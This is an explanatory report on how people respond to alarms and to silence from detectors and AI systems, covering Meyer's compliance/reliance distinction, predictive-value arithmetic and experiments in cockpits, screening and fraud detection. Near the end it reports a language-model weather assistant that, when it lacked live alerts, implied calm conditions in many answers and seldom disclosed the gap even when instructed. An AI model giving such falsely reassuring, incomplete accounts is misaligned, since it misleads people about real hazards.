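# Compliance and reliance when AI systems flag or stay silent

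## What compliance and reliance mean

Compliance and reliance are terms from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, for two responses to a warning system. Compliance is the tendency to act on a warning as if something were wrong. Reliance is the tendency to take no precautions as long as no warning comes. Joachim Meyer proposed the distinction in the early 2000s, with pilots and factory inspectors in mind. It applies to any system that flags some cases and not others, including many AI systems. A bank's fraud model, for example, stops a few payments and lets the rest through.

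### A detector with two messages

The simplest alarm is binary. A detector examines a case, such as a payment, a suitcase or an engine, scores how suspicious it looks, and flags it if the score is above a threshold. A flag is a message that the case may be bad and needs attention. Silence is the absence of a flag for any reason. In laboratory experiments, a green light often stands in for silence. Elsewhere, the person usually gets no signal, which can also mean that the system never examined the case.

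The scores of good and bad cases overlap, so any detector makes mistakes. A flag on a bad case is a hit, a flag on a good case is a false alarm, and silence on a bad case is a miss. Signal detection theory, a method from the 1940s for analyzing such decisions, treats the detector's ability to tell good cases from bad ones and the placement of its threshold as separate factors. As Meyer and Kuchar (2020) explain in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also flags more good ones, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better detector can reduce both misses and false alarms at once.

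Lowering an alarm's threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. In a cockpit experiment reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots steer while a display warned them of aircraft on a collision course. Each run contained 80 aircraft, 46 of them real conflicts. With a neutral threshold, the display flagged 36 of the conflicts and 10 of the 34 harmless aircraft. With a lower threshold, it flagged 42 conflicts and 16 harmless aircraft, adding six hits and six false alarms. Designers of safety alarms usually accept that tradeoff because they assume a miss is worse than a false alarm.

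### What a flag is worth, and what silence is worth

A person who sees a flag needs to know what share of flagged cases are bad, which is the positive predictive value (PPV). A person who sees no flag needs to know what share of unflagged cases are good, which is the negative predictive value (NPV).

Take 10,000 cases, of which 100 are bad. The system flags 90 of the bad cases and 495 of the good ones.

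| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The PPV is 90 out of 585, or 15.4%. The NPV is 9,405 out of 9,415, or 99.9%. Although this detector catches nine in ten bad cases and wrongly flags only one in twenty good cases, more than five in six of its flags are false.

Bayes' rule gives the same PPV without the table. In the notation of *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a paper on screening whole populations for a few wanted people, π is the base rate (the share of all cases that are bad), s is the share of bad cases that the system flags, and q is the share of good cases that it flags:

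$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + q(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} = 0.154$$

The NPV has the matching form:

$$\text{NPV} = \frac{(1-q)(1-\pi)}{(1-q)(1-\pi) + (1-s)\pi} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.99}{0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.10 \times 0.01} = 0.999$$

The PPV is low mainly because the base rate is low. If half of the 10,000 cases were bad, the same detector would flag 4,500 bad cases and 250 good ones, giving a PPV of 94.7% and an NPV of 90.5%. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* states that flags lose their meaning once false flags, roughly the population times the false-positive rate q, far outnumber true ones. In the original example, about 500 flags are false and 90 are true.

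The base rate also inflates the NPV, since 99% of the cases are good before the system checks them. Silence lowers the chance that a case is bad from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940, while a flag raises it to about 1 in 6.5. A system with an NPV of 99.9% can still miss a tenth of the bad cases.

### Meyer's distinction

The idea first appeared as an interpretation of experimental data. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) had students sort items in a simulated production task with the help of a binary warning. The students partly adjusted to how good the warning was, but kept responding to warnings that carried no information. Meyer suggested that the results pointed to two dimensions of trust in a warning system. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) developed this into a general analysis, using the simplified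 example of a cockpit sensor that warns the pilot of carburetor ice, which can cause the engine to fail.

A compliant pilot acts as if the carburetor is iced when the warning comes on, and a reliant pilot does not check for ice while the warning is off. A pilot can have one habit without the other. One might act on every warning but still check for ice when the warning is off. Another might have seen so many false warnings that they barely glance at a new one, yet feel sure that real ice would set it off.

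Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids Into Multi-Task Situations*, a dissertation on cockpit alerts, describes how reliance frees the pilot's attention for other tasks. If the pilot stops checking altogether, however, then on the rare occasions when the aid misses something, the pilot will miss it too. Compliance brings quick responses, but a pilot who changes course on an alert without verifying it will sometimes do so unnecessarily. Even a pilot who only verifies the alert has to interrupt another task and then resume it.

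Meyer's analysis is also normative, meaning that it concerns how people ought to respond. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, state the claim most plainly. Of the two values, compliance should depend only on the PPV and reliance only on the NPV. A pilot looking at a lit warning needs to know how often lit warnings mean ice, not how often there is ice when the warning is unlit. In practice, people may not keep compliance and reliance separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms weakened both.

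The algebra in Meyer and Kuchar's paper makes the claim exact. A person usually has some evidence besides the alarm: the sound of the engine, or the look of the payment. Measure the strength of that evidence by how many times likelier it is if the case is bad than if it is good. The person should treat the case as bad when the strength exceeds a certain bar, and the alarm's message moves the bar:

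$$\text{bar after a flag} = U \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \qquad \text{bar after silence} = U \times \frac{\text{NPV}}{1-\text{NPV}}$$

U is the loss from acting on a good case divided by the loss from letting a bad one pass. The threshold for acting on a flag does not depend on the negative predictive value (NPV), and the threshold for trusting silence does not depend on the positive predictive value (PPV).

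In the 10,000-case example, with both errors equally harmful, the bar for acting is 99 for a person with no system. A flag lowers it to 5.5 and silence raises it to 940.5. Most flags are false, so even after a flag the person needs fairly good evidence of their own before acting. If a missed bad case does a hundred times as much harm as a wasted intervention, the bar after a flag falls to 0.055, and the person should act on every flag unless their own evidence favors a good case by more than eighteen to one. After silence the bar is 9.4, which is still high enough to justify leaving most unflagged cases alone. A PPV of 15.4% is therefore no reason in itself to ignore flags, because how much compliance it warrants depends on how harmful each error is.

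Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person who gives too much weight to a weak aid's messages can do worse than they would alone, and that a person who gives too little weight to a strong aid's messages does worse than the aid would alone.

### Why one trust score cannot describe both

Surveys often measure people's trust in a system as a single number, but in the example no single number suits both flags and silence. The system is right about 9,495 of the 10,000 cases, or 95%. Someone who trusted every message that much would take nearly all 585 flagged cases for bad ones, when 495 of them are good. The same person would expect one unflagged case in twenty to be bad, when the true figure is about one in 940.

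Moving the threshold should push compliance and reliance in opposite directions. Suppose the scores of good and bad cases follow bell curves of equal width, as in the standard model, and the operator raises the threshold until the system flags only 1% of the good cases. It then flags 99 good cases and about 73 bad ones. The PPV rises from 15.4% to 42.4%, so people should comply more. The misses rise from 10 to 27, which makes an unflagged case about two and a half times as likely to be bad as before, so people should rely less. A single score for compliance and reliance can't show both changes. Wickens and Colcombe expect that, in practice, reliance will rise and compliance will fall as designers lower a threshold.

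Measuring compliance and reliance requires an unaided baseline, which is how the same people judge the same kind of case without the system. An analyst who blocks a flagged payment might have blocked it anyway, in which case the flag changed nothing. Wiczorek and colleagues use each person's cutoff, a number that is lower the more readily the person calls a case bad. Compliance is the unaided cutoff minus the cutoff after a flag. Reliance is the cutoff after silence minus the unaided cutoff. A value of zero means the flag or silence had no effect.

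Meyer and Kuchar calculate an ideal user's cutoffs for an example in which the person and the aid are equally good at telling bad cases from good ones and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. The cutoff is −0.693 without the aid, −1.321 after a flag and 0.313 after silence. Ideal compliance is therefore about 0.63 and ideal reliance about 1.01, so even an ideal user would show two different amounts of trust in the same system.

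### The other meaning of "reliance"

Most recent research on people and AI uses "reliance" in a much wider sense, to mean accepting AI advice of any kind. *Trust in automation*, an earlier review by Lee and See, uses the word for depending on automation in general. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found the wide sense throughout the 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions they reviewed. In these studies, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Two common measures are the agreement fraction, which is how often the person's decision matches the advice, and the switch fraction, which is how often the person changes an initial answer after seeing the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds the weight of advice, a continuous measure of how far a person's answer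 moves toward the AI's.

The experimental design behind these measures differs from how an alarm works. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people first decided on their own, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their answer. The AI advises on every case, unlike a detector that flags about 585 cases and stays silent on 9,415. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, when the person's first answer already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it. When bad cases are rare, the first answer matches the advice in most cases.

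Agreement is especially misleading when flags are rare. A reviewer who approved all 10,000 cases in the example without reading any flags would agree with the system on 94% of cases, the 9,415 it left unflagged, while complying with none of its flags.

Over-reliance in the wide sense also combines two different failures. A person can accept a false alarm, which is compliance with a bad flag, or accept a miss, which is reliance on a bad silence. A single total can hide which failure is more common. In the radiology study *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants read medical images, some of them borderline, with the help of a classifier. When the researchers scored the borderline images as healthy, they counted 354 cases of over-reliance, of which 247 were accepted false alarms. When they scored the same images as diseased, they counted 533 cases, all of them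 accepted misses. A designer trying to reduce over-reliance would want fewer flags in the first situation and more in the second.

From here on, "reliance" has Meyer's narrow meaning of taking no precautions when there is no flag. The text notes where a cited study uses the word to mean accepting AI advice of any kind.

This report examines fraud detectors, content moderation systems, AI code reviewers and systems that hand uncertain cases to a person. It also covers language models when they decline to answer or attach a warning to an answer, although it is less clear whether an answer without a warning counts as silence.

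## Whether people really respond to alarms and to silence separately

Experiments only partly support the idea that compliance and reliance are separate. In several, false alarms made people less responsive to flags and also less willing to trust silence. In others, false alarms did not reduce trust in silence. Misses usually weakened reliance but not compliance.

### The independence claim

The strict version of Meyer's distinction, which researchers call independence, says that false alarms affect only compliance and misses affect only reliance. The argument has four steps:

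1. People learn how often flags are right and how often silence is right, and they keep the two apart.
2. Their response to a flag depends only on how often flags are right, and their response to silence only on how often silence is right.
3. False alarms make flags less trustworthy but not silence, and misses make silence less trustworthy but not flags.
4. So false alarms lower only compliance, and misses lower only reliance.

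Steps 1 and 2 are claims about psychology. Meyer argued that people ought to behave this way, which leaves open whether they do.

The arithmetic in step 3 is only roughly true, because every false alarm takes a good case out of the unflagged group and so lowers the NPV a little. Suppose half of all cases are bad and a detector flags 90% of them. If it also flags 10% of the good cases, the NPV is 90%. If it flags 50% of the good cases, the NPV falls to 83%, even though the detector misses no more bad cases. The drop is tiny when bad cases are rare. But in laboratory studies, where often half the cases are bad, adding false alarms can give people a sound reason to rely less on the detector's silence. A clean test therefore holds the NPV fixed while the PPV changes, or uses a detector that never misses.

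### Why the tests need a baseline

A test also has to measure the unaided baseline. Suppose someone working alone calls 80% of the bad cases bad, and 20% of the good ones. After a flag, the figures rise to 95% and 49%. After silence, they fall to 63% and 9%. Signal detection theory turns each pair into a single cutoff:

$$C = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_{\text{hit}} + z_{\text{false alarm}})$$

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. The cutoff is 0 without the aid, −0.81 after a flag and 0.50 after silence, so compliance (the size of the shift after a flag) is 0.81 and reliance (the size of the shift after silence) is 0.50.

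A researcher who compares flagged cases only with unflagged ones sees a gap of 1.31, and the baseline drops out of the sum:

$$(C_{\text{alone}} - C_{\text{flag}}) + (C_{\text{silence}} - C_{\text{alone}}) = C_{\text{silence}} - C_{\text{flag}}$$

The same gap would appear if compliance were 1.31 and the person ignored silence. Error rates can mislead in the same way. This person misses 37% of the bad cases after silence and 5% after a flag, which makes silence look very harmful. But the person would have missed 20% working alone, so silence added 17 percentage points and the flag removed 15.

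Patterson and Kunar (2024) ran into this limit in *The message matters*, which simulated an AI aid for breast screening. In four experiments, 152 students searched mammograms for a cancer that was present in 10% of the images. The aid flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images, which gives a PPV of 18% and an NPV of 95%. In two of the experiments it showed no message on the remaining images, and in the other two it called cancer absent or unlikely. Students missed more cancers when the aid failed to flag them, which Patterson and Kunar call over-reliance, their term for accepting either kind of error from the aid. Students missed fewer cancers when the aid gave a definite "Cancer Present" message and otherwise stayed silent.

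But every student had the aid throughout, so the data can't show how many of those cancers the same students would have missed without it. Patterson and Kunar cite earlier mammogram experiments that included an unaided condition. In those experiments, people missed more cancers when an aid failed to mark them than when there was no aid.

### Experiments in which false alarms weakened reliance

In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, 32 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. These failures occurred in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials. One group worked without an aid, and the other three each had a different aid that spoke when it detected a failure. One aid was perfect. The false-alarm-prone aid caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials.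 The miss-prone aid gave no false alarms but caught only 8 failures.

The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its silence was always right, and the experimenters had told students which kind of error to expect. If people responded to alarms and to silence independently, these students would not have checked the gauge until the aid raised an alarm, as students with the perfect aid could. Instead, their tracking suffered. Average tracking error, measured before any alarm or failure in each trial, was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid, 182 with the miss-prone aid, and between about 100 and 130 in the other two groups.

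Misses had no such effect on compliance. When the miss-prone aid did give an alarm, students pressed the key in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, longer than students with no aid (0.91 seconds).

Anticipation could explain the result. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so a student could be almost certain that an alarm was coming and might look at the gauge to prepare. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but thought it fitted poorly with how slowly those students then responded. The aids were also extreme, since at least one of each aid's two messages, alarm or silence, was always correct.

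Wiczorek and colleagues used imperfect aids and measured each student against their own baseline. Sixty students saw a blurred grid of nine digits for two seconds and had to say whether it contained a 3, which half of the grids did. With the aid, a red or green cue appeared before each grid. After every answer, the students learned whether they were right. Each student did 40 trials alone and then 100 with the aid, and repeated both.

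In two of the four groups, red cues were right 90% of the time, while green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time. In the other two groups, the researchers fixed the accuracy of the green cues at 90% and varied that of the red ones. Compliance was above zero in both groups that tested it, and the accuracy of the green cues made no detectable difference. With 15 students per group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

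By contrast, students relied on green cues only when the red cues were right 95% of the time, even though green cues were right 90% of the time in both groups that tested reliance. With red cues right 75% of the time, reliance was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and repeating the aided block did not restore it.

The loss was large compared with an ideal user's reliance. With an NPV of 90% and equal penalties for both errors, an ideal user overrules a green cue only when the likelihood ratio against it exceeds 9. On the cutoff scale, this threshold is the natural logarithm of 9 divided by the person's unaided ability to tell the grids apart. Among students with the weaker aids, that ability averaged about 1.0 in the first block and 1.4 in the third, so ideal reliance fell from roughly 2.2 to 1.6.

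Response times showed a milder version of the same effect. Students gave correct answers faster after a green cue than when working alone, so they were still using the green cues to some degree. The gain was 0.42 seconds when red cues were right 75% of the time and 0.94 seconds when red cues were right 95% of the time. Students' ratings of their own confidence showed no effect of the red cues, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the crossover.

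False alarms and misses can each affect both compliance and reliance. Rice (2009), in *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation*, had participants search aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that was between 55% and 100% reliable. False alarms greatly reduced compliance and misses greatly reduced reliance, but each type of error also slightly reduced the other response.

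### Experiments without a crossover

The largest set of experiments suggests the opposite. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested 256 people in four experiments on a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system checked containers, and participants decided which ones to rework while doing other tasks. The system always flagged 80% of the bad containers and 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied only the share of bad containers, from 5% to 81%. This raised the share of alarms that were correct (PPV) from 10% to 90% and lowered the share of silences that were correct (NPV) from 98% to 41%.

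In one of the experiments, 80 students could spend about eight seconds checking a container's raw data before they decided. Students who faced the most false alarms relied most on silence. Nine in ten of their alarms were false, but their green lights were right 98% of the time, and they checked almost none of the green lights. When green lights were right 93% of the time, students checked about 40% of them, although a larger share of their alarms was true. If false alarms strongly reduced reliance, the group with 90% false alarms should have relied on silence least.

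In this design, the PPV rose whenever the NPV fell, so the effect of the NPV could have hidden a small crossover. In another of the experiments, 56 students had no way to check, and almost all of them left green lights alone as long as the NPV was 86% or higher. Without other information, that was the best choice, so a modest loss of trust would not have shown.

The same experiments show that compliance depends heavily on what else a person can do. When students could not check alarms, they acted on only about 16% of them at a PPV of 10%, and on nearly all of them at 70% or 90%. At a PPV of 50% or less, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than nine in ten alarms, a pattern researchers call the cry-wolf effect. When students could check, they hardly ever ignored alarms, and they checked most of them even when 90% were false. When the researchers added a third task, the cry-wolf effect partly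 returned.

Compliance does not always follow the PPV, though. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, an experiment on spotting road hazards, participants ignored the warnings whether or not the system was fairly reliable.

Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiments also partly fit the idea that people respond to alarms and to silence independently. Lowering the alert threshold reduced the PPV from 78% to 72% and raised the NPV from 71% to 82%. Pilots' average steering error fell from 274 to 245, which suggests that they spent less time watching for aircraft the alert might miss. However, the experiment compared two groups of only 12 pilots, and false alarms were less of a problem than with most alarms in use. In simulated baggage screening, *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* found no general difference between the effects of false alarms and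 misses on speed or accuracy.

### Salience and the fear of missing something

One explanation of the crossover is that people notice false alarms more than misses. A false alarm interrupts them to check something that turns out to be fine, while a miss may go unnoticed for a long time, or forever. Dixon and colleagues suggested that because false alarms are visible and annoying, they could make people see the whole system as error-prone and no longer distinguish its flags from its silence.

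Researchers have tested this in two baggage-screening experiments that made false alarms and misses equally visible. The aid gave its verdict in a text message on every trial, and a second message gave feedback. False alarms still led to worse performance and less use of the aid than misses did. The difference shrank in the second experiment, which worded the aid's false alarms as neutral messages instead of explicit misjudgments. So people's responses seem to depend on how an error is framed, as well as how easily they can see it.

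The students in Wiczorek and colleagues' study also saw a cue and got feedback on every trial, which is evidence that visibility isn't the whole explanation. People may still pay more attention to trials with a warning, even if the display shows both messages in the same way.

Another possibility is that people fear missing a bad case more than acting on a good one. Any sign of a poor system could then end their reliance on it. The students in Manzey and colleagues' study behaved as this account predicts. When an alarm had a 10% chance of being false, they usually acted on it without checking. When it had a 10% chance of being true, they nearly always checked it, although the penalty for a wrong decision was the same either way.

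Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, tried to change this fear directly. They gave 72 students the same digit-search task, but told half that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system and the other half that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. Students could give up a few points to look at an image again before answering.

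With the false-alarm-prone aid, students in the cancer group often looked again after both alarms and all-clears, while those in the tissue group rarely looked again after either. Even with an aid whose two messages were equally accurate, students looked again more often after an all-clear. These results only partly support the fear account, because changing the cover story made little difference to students with the other two aids, and the three-way statistical test of whether the crossover depended on risk was not significant.

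### One kind of trust or two

If people have a single level of trust in a system, every error lowers it, and both compliance and reliance fall. This would explain why false alarms affect reliance. It can also explain why misses sometimes don't affect compliance, if compliance falls only after a large loss of trust.

If compliance and reliance both rise with a single level of trust, then whichever of two aids gets less compliance must also get less reliance. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) provides data that test this prediction. The study tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots who flew a simulated drone and searched the ground for targets while an automated aid monitored the drone's gauges for failures. The false-alarm-prone aid gave three false alarms and missed one of the ten failures. The miss-prone aid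 gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

| Aid | Time to first look at the gauges after an alarm (busy periods) | Share of gaze on the gauges (quiet periods) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 s (after the failure itself) | 13.0% |
| Perfect | 4.5 s | 5.7% |
| False-alarm-prone | 16 s | 11.3% |
| Miss-prone | 4.0 s | 18.6% |

After an alarm, pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid were four times slower to look than pilots with the miss-prone aid, so they complied less. They also spent a smaller share of their time looking at the gauges when no alarm was sounding, so they relied more. A single level of trust can't explain both results. False alarms still seem to have reduced reliance somewhat, since these pilots looked at the gauges twice as much as pilots with the perfect aid. Part of that extra watching was reasonable, because the false-alarm-prone aid missed one failure.

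Rice's weapon search showed the same reversal, with lower compliance for the false-alarm-prone aid and lower reliance for the miss-prone one. *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Rice and Hunt, 2009) reported a similar target-search experiment and concluded that only a theory with more than one process fits the results. Dixon and colleagues acknowledged that their data don't settle the matter. Their false-alarm-prone aid got less compliance than the miss-prone aid and no more reliance, which a single level of trust can explain.

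Chancey's 2016 dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, measured trust as well as behavior. Eighty-eight people flew a simulator while responding to a signaling system that was 90% or 60% reliable. Its errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others. Reliability affected compliance only in the false-alarm group and reliance only in the miss group, which matches the independence claim.

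Chancey then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through a third variable, here participants' ratings of trust. The false alarm rate affected both compliance and reliance through trust, but only among participants in the high-risk condition. The effect on reliance through trust was evidently too weak to show in the group's overall behavior. Misses did not affect reliance through trust. Chancey concluded that compliance and reliance do not reflect two independent types of trust.

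On this reading, false alarms lower people's general opinion of the system, while a miss teaches them to watch for more misses whatever their opinion. The evidence that trust affects how people respond to alarms is correlational, and people who stop responding may lower their trust ratings to match. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, also found that people who trusted an aid more relied on it more. Their 80 students used aids whose red and green cues were equally accurate, so the result can't show whether false alarms alone would have reduced reliance. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out that compliance and reliance describe observable behavior, and that neither term implies trust is the cause.

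### False alarms as evidence about the detector

The crossover could also be sensible. Meyer's normative claim assumes that people know the PPV and the NPV. A new user knows neither and has to estimate both from the errors they see.

Suppose half of all cases are bad, and a person thinks a detector is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong detector flags 90% of bad cases and 10% of good ones, while a weak one flags 60% of bad cases and 40% of good ones. Silence is right 90% of the time if the detector is strong and 60% if it is weak, so the person expects silence to be right 75% of the time. Then the detector flags a good case. A weak detector is four times as likely to do that, so the chance that this one is strong drops from 50% to 20%. The person should now expect silence to be right only 66% of the time, even though they haven't seen the detector miss a bad case.

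How a false alarm should affect reliance on a detector's silence depends on what the person is unsure about. If they know how well the detector separates signal from noise but not where its threshold lies, a false alarm suggests a low threshold. A detector with a low threshold misses less, so the person should rely more on its silence. Dixon and colleagues' students knew that their aid leaned toward false alarms, and they still watched the gauge while it was silent. Rational inference is therefore at best part of the explanation for their behavior.

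If inference explained the crossover, people who already knew the detector's error rates would not show it. Manzey and colleagues gave participants a table of the alarm's actual hits, misses and false alarms before the main trials, and found no clear crossover. This result fits the inference explanation, although their experiments differ from the others in many ways. Wiczorek and colleagues' students had to learn the error rates from feedback. In the group whose red cues were right 75% of the time, each aided block had about 38 green cues, of which about four were wrong. By the second block, a student who kept count would have known that green cues were usually right, but reliance did not recover.

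A deployed detector offers much less feedback. In the fraud example with 10,000 payments, the detector would raise 495 false alarms and miss only 10 frauds, and the user would learn of a miss only if someone later discovered the fraud. Nearly all of the user's evidence about the detector would come from its flags. A user who judged the whole system by those flags would distrust its silence too, although 99.9% of the payments it leaves unflagged are legitimate.

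## What an AI system's silence can mean and how to check it

Outside the laboratory, silence is usually just a blank where a flag would have been, and quite different events can leave the same blank.

### Five kinds of silence

A system can leave a case unflagged for any of these reasons:

- It checked the case and judged it good. A fraud model gives a grocery payment a score of 0.02 and lets it through.
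- It checked the case, and the score fell just under the threshold. With the threshold at 0.80, a payment that scores 0.79 goes through exactly as the groceries did.
- It found a problem and withheld it. An AI code reviewer, which comments on proposed changes to software, finds twelve bugs but may post only ten comments.
- It never checked the case. The fraud model takes too long to answer, and the payment goes through without a score.
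- It decided the case and told nobody. An insurer's software pays every claim that scores below the threshold, and no employee learns that the claim existed.

An unannounced decision can overlap with the other kinds, since the software may have scored the claim 0.02, 0.79 or not at all.

Some AI code reviewers withhold findings. Google's *Customize Gemini Code Assist behavior in GitHub* lists settings for the company's AI reviewer, including a maximum number of comments and a minimum severity. By default, there is no maximum and the minimum severity is medium. The settings file of Bazel, a tool for building software, raises the minimum to critical, so programmers on that project see no comment about a bug that the reviewer rates high rather than critical. Qodo's reviewer withholds less. According to the company's *Configure severity thresholds*, a finding too minor for a comment beside the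 code still appears in the review summary.

AI code reviewers also leave some code unchecked. Until August 2026, GitHub's Copilot reviewer could not review a change of more than 300 files or 20,000 lines (GitHub, 2026). It also skips files that a customer has excluded under GitHub's content exclusion rules. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot makes no comment in 29% of its reviews and defends this with the phrase "Silence is better than noise." A programmer who gets no comments can't tell whether Copilot found nothing or found only things it rated too minor to raise.

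### The smoke alarm with a dead battery

Developers measure the NPV only on cases that the system has scored. Suppose the fraud detector in the 10,000-payment example skips another 1,000 payments during an outage, and 1% of them are fraudulent, as in the rest. The bank now has 10,415 unflagged payments, and 20 of them are fraudulent instead of 10. The developer's NPV is still 99.9%. A payment that the detector checked and passed has about a 1 in 940 chance of being fraudulent, while a skipped one has a 1 in 100 chance, and the two look the same to the bank's staff.

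Skipped cases may also be worse than average. Copilot's old limit excluded the largest changes. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, tested an assistant built on the language model Claude that advises people about dangerous weather. Four of the 585 requests returned nothing, probably because the answers hit a length limit. Three of the four concerned places with an active official alert.

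Silence from a smoke alarm is good evidence that there is no fire if the alarm works, but no evidence if its battery is dead. A family that goes to bed without checking the stove is relying on the alarm in either case, because Meyer's term describes what people do. But only the working alarm has an NPV. With the dead one, the chance of a fire is the same as if there were no alarm, and a family that has stopped checking the stove is less safe than one that never bought an alarm and still checks. Readers who take a post without a fact-check label to be true may be making the same mistake if no fact-checker has looked at it.

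A smoke alarm chirps when its battery runs low, so people can tell a failing alarm from one that has detected no smoke. Many AI systems have no such signal, and Fadurudeen's results suggest that a language model won't reliably provide one. The study replayed 69 cases with real alerts from the US National Weather Service. When the assistant could see the alerts, none of its answers implied that conditions were calm. When it couldn't, 26 of the 69 answers (38%) did, although none stated outright that there was no alert. Instructing the assistant to disclose that it couldn't see live alerts did not help. It did so in only 12 answers, and 31 answers still implied calm.

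One person, who had also built the assistant, labeled all the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain. Fadurudeen recommends that assistants distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked." The full version of the assistant does this for places outside the United States, where the surrounding software marks the location as unsupported instead of giving the model an empty list of alerts.

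### Reliance by a person and by an organization

An analyst relies on the detector when they see an unflagged payment, relax and move on. A bank can also build reliance on the detector into its process by sending its analysts only the 585 flagged payments and letting the other 9,415 through without any analyst seeing them.

This can reasonably be called reliance in Meyer's sense, since the bank takes no precautions when there is no flag. Meyer's rule about how people ought to respond also applies, because a manager deciding whether to review unflagged payments needs the NPV and the cost of each kind of error. Reviewing all 9,415 would find at most 10 frauds. At $5 per review, that is at least $4,700 per fraud, and the bank may reasonably decide not to review them.

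The argument against applying Meyer's analysis to a bank's payment process is that Meyer was analyzing a person who sees the display and has other evidence, such as the sound of the engine. That person can rely on the display to varying degrees and adjust with experience. The students in Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment stopped relying on green cues when too many red ones were false. The bank's process doesn't adjust in this way, so unflagged payments keep going through even if its 495 false alarms exhaust the analysts. The process also removes the chance for a person to catch what the system missed.

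Both arguments are right about different things. The negative predictive value (NPV) should govern an organization's reliance on the system's silence, as it governs a person's. But experiments on attention and trust can't predict an organization's reliance, because a manager sets it as a policy. For the same reason, an organization should be compared with what it did before it had the system, not with the unaided judgment of a person who never sees the case.

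### When silence leaves people worse off than no aid

When an aid misses a bad case, its silence can leave people worse off than if they had no aid. The best-known evidence comes from breast screening. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 experienced readers the mammograms of 60 women, half of whom had cancer, along with a computer tool that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included many cancers that the tool had missed. The readers did not know this, and all of them had used the tool in an earlier trial in which it missed far fewer. A separate group of 19 readers judged the same images without the tool. The table shows how often each group correctly recalled women for further tests.

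| What the tool did with the cancer | Readers with the tool | Readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% |

Some of these cancers were probably invisible on the images. When the researchers excluded six such cases, the figures for unmarked cancers rose to 33% and 54%, and the gap remained. They did not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the aided readers also did somewhat worse on cancers that the tool had marked, though that difference could be due to chance. But a difference in qualifications is unlikely to explain the gap, because 12 of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 unaided readers.

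Silence also had a benefit. On healthy images without marks, the aided readers were right 94% of the time and the unaided readers 88%. In the earlier trial, images with no marks had been unusual and mostly healthy, so readers had reason to find them reassuring. Alberdi and colleagues suggested that this could lead to a missed cancer because readers may have searched unmarked images less thoroughly, or may have noticed something suspicious and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it. Citing Meyer, they added that missing a hazard because no warning came is not necessarily an error, since the benefits of relying on the system may outweigh the harms.

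The effect may differ among readers. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) found that the tool's marks helped readers who were worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue and hindered those who were better at it.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had the same 120 senior medical students prescribe drugs for nine fictional patients, with and without software alerts. Each list of drugs contained one dangerous error. The students missed 49% of the errors when the software had no alerts, 8% when it correctly warned of the error, and 78% when it had alerts but didn't warn of the error. They had been told to double-check the alerts against a drug reference, which was available throughout.

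The 78% doesn't measure the effect of silence alone, however, because whenever the software failed to warn of the real error, it also gave a false alert about a safe drug on the same list. A student who had just dealt with that alert may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. The experiment can't separate this effect from reliance on silence.

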